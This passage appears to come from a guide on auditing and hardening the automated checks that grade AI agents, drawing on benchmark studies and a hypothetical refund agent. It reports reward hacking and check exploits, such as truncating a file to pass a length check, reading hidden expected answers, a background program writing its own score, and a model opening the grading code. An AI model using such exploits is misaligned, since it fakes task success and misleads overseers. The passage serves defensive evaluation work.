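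The loop attacks a check before anyone relies on it, while a related method starts from real work that the check has accepted. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing agent that lists what the request asked for, looks for a requirement that the work seems to break, and writes a new test for it. The test counts only if the reference solution passes and the submitted work fails. A second agent then confirms, from the request alone, that the requirement is real.

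Running each test on the reference solution catches tests whose expected results are wrong. Checking each test against the request helps avoid rejecting work that differs from the reference in ways the request allows.

The audit refuted 1,545 (34.4%) of 4,487 pieces of work that had passed the checks in five coding benchmarks. This lowered the share of all attempts counted as solved from 50.6% to 33.2%. The refutation rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, whose tests were newly written to avoid weak ones. One DeepSWE check compared the lengths of two compressed files without trying to open them, so an agent passed by cutting the end off its file.

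Most of these failures were hard to foresee. Yao and colleagues also tried writing extra tests before looking at any submissions. On three of the benchmarks, those tests caught 13.4% of the failures the full audit found, and a rival method of the same kind caught 9.9%.

A cheaper version audits a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the failures at 15.4% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only 49.2% of its refusals. The researchers mainly blame vague requests. If a request only hints at a behaviour, one test for it can fail every submission based on a different interpretation, and nobody reviews those cases again. The cheaper version is better for choosing which submissions to review than for refusing them.

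An auditor might notice that the refund agent refused a request, apparently because it counted the return period from the order date instead of the delivery date. The auditor could then write a clear request for which the two dates give different answers, confirm the right answer with the reference model of the policy, and give the request to the agent. A wrong answer would prove the misreading, and the auditor could add the request to the permanent tests.

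### Openings around the check

Reviewers can find some weaknesses without attacking a check. Shao and colleagues examined the files, inputs and scoring process of all 36 tasks in AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering work, and found a usable shortcut in 24. In 19 of these, the agent could access information meant to be hidden, or the scoring process had a gap. Four others had publicly known answers, and one used predictable data.

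Agents do not always take available shortcuts. In one task, the agent could have read the expected results in a folder, but it wrote a genuine program and never used them. In another, every timed run sorted the same numbers, so a stored answer would have scored well, yet the agent wrote a real sorting program. A third task asked for a search for the most efficient design, and the agent submitted the published optimum and got full marks. The paper's abstract describes the 24 tasks as showing "exposures and reward hacking", although the detailed audit counts only the exposures.

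Even if one agent does the task honestly, a gap in the check still needs closing because the next agent may exploit it. The audit can also find checks that fail an agent regardless of its work. In one AutoLab task, inconsistent settings could force a score of zero whatever the agent did.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of 69 long programming projects. Each project has 5 to 15 steps, and each step has its own check, which runs in a separate environment on a copy of the agent's work. While building the benchmark, the researchers attacked early versions of the checks and turned each successful attack into a new test. They then confirmed that the new test stopped the attack and that the reference solutions still passed.

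| What the early check left open | Result of the attack | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A program left running by the agent could write the score | Pass | Send the score by a route that the agent can't write to |
| The agent's program could read the expected answers | 62 of 133 cases passed | Run it without permission to read them |
| The check counted warnings, and the agent could switch them off | Pass on that check | Record warnings inside the running program |
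| Timed runs repeated the same inputs | Speedup of 194 times, against 38 for the reference solution | Change the input for every run |

A step also scores zero if the program doesn't build, a test group runs fewer tests than it declares, or grading takes too long. Each step's new requirements include cases that the previous step's code fails, so an agent that changes nothing can't pass.

### What the agent should be allowed to see

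Opus 5 beat the hardened Terminal-Bench checks in 12.1% of attempts when it couldn't see their code and in 63.1% when it could. Much of the checks' strength therefore depends on keeping the code hidden. Zhong and colleagues consider this acceptable because an agent in training or evaluation normally sees only the task. But developers have to enforce that restriction, because an agent may otherwise open the checking program and read it, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did in Thaman's benchmark.

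Hiding everything from the agent also causes problems. The coding agents that rebuilt Microsoft's data table without access to the tests missed many of its behaviours. An agent can't meet a requirement it doesn't know about, and rejecting its work for breaking a rule it wasn't told is a false reject.

A workable compromise is to publish the requirements and hide the test cases. Zeng, Liu and Lin state every graded requirement in the instructions or in a document that the instructions cite, and many steps come with public tests for debugging. In most of the projects, the final check uses different, hidden cases. In one project, a web-page layout engine by Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of certain elements wrong. That feature had 2 public tests and 22 hidden ones. Better coverage in the public tests might have helped the agent find the fault without revealing the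 hidden cases.

Secrecy also makes a check's errors harder to notice. Terminal-Bench announced that an AI judge would examine all passing runs on its public leaderboard, that submitters could challenge the judge's findings, and that the judge would be published. Publishing the judge helps honest submitters test their work beforehand, but it also lets dishonest ones practise getting past it. A company can get most of the benefit of openness by explaining each refusal to a person who can appeal, while telling the agent only which published requirement it failed.

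For the refund agent, the policy, the six criteria and a few dozen worked examples should be visible. The invented requests, the reviewers' sample and the code of the checks should stay hidden. The invented requests must also look ordinary. If their order numbers fall outside the normal range, an agent could apply the policy to those requests and refuse all others.

### Deciding whether to release a check

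The loop's stopping rule is too weak to use as a release rule. If an attack works 63% of the time, there is a 5% chance that three attempts will all fail. To conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of attacks succeed, the company needs 59 failed attacks in a row, all of them after the last repair.

Repeating the test until it comes out clean would defeat its purpose, because a flawed check can eventually pass by luck. Suppose each new version of the check still lets through 5% of attacks. A batch of 60 attacks has about a 5% chance of finding nothing, but over ten versions the chance of at least one clean batch is about 38%. Testing the same version with a second batch makes a lucky pass unlikely, since both batches would come out clean only 0.2% of the time.

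These calculations treat attempts as independent. Sixty attempts by one model may all overlook the same gap, so the company should split them between models from different developers and leave out the model that took part in the repairs. People should also attack the checks, because all eight published Terminal-Bench exploits in the June study came from human researchers.

A release rule for the refund desk could look like this:

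| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Attack budget | 120 attempts without the checks' code and 60 with it, in a copy of the refund system with no real money |
| When to stop repairing | Two clean batches of 60 without the code. After three failed versions, redesign the check |
| Residual rate allowed | None of the 120. With the code, at most 6 of 60, and none that sends money to the wrong person |
| Honest work | Every saved day of correct decisions passes, and so do fresh queues that contain unusual but valid cases |
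| What stays hidden | Invented requests, the choice of sample and the checks' code |

Six successful attacks in 60 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 20%. The company should accept that rate only if it knows why each attack worked, closing the gap would make the check reject honest work, and another safeguard, such as the daily human review, is likely to catch the result. Some gaps can't be closed by changing the check alone. One Terminal-Bench task asked the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the check could detect only that the file was gone. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different environment.

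The permitted rate of successful attacks also depends on use. If each attack has a 5% chance of success, an agent that attacks once every working day has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 working days. The limit should be lower if the company also trains the agent on these checks, because each success reinforces the attack. Zeng and colleagues, citing Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), say that environments open to reward hacking contribute disproportionately to misaligned models. Anthropic has since renewed its efforts to fix or remove such environments, and says that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance.

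A release decision holds only for the system that the company tested. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, the agent, the software that runs it or the scoring changes. Terminal-Bench's version numbers show how much must be redone after a change. A change to the tasks, the instructions or the agents' tools requires rerunning the agents. A change to the check, such as closing a loophole or relaxing a rule that was too strict, requires regrading their earlier work. Changes to descriptive information require neither.

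Regrading shows how the new check treats old work, but not how an agent would attack it, so the refund desk needs fresh attacks as well:

| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| A new model runs the agent | Run honest work and the full attack budget again |
| The agent gets a new tool | The same, after listing what the tool can change |
| Someone edits a check | Regrade saved work, then attack the new version |
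| The pass mark or the way results combine changes | Regrade saved work, then attack the new rule |

New tools are easy to overlook because the checks stay the same. Suppose the company lets the agent issue store credit. The Payments criterion counts only what the payment processor sends, so an agent could refund a customer's card, add the same amount in credit and still pass.
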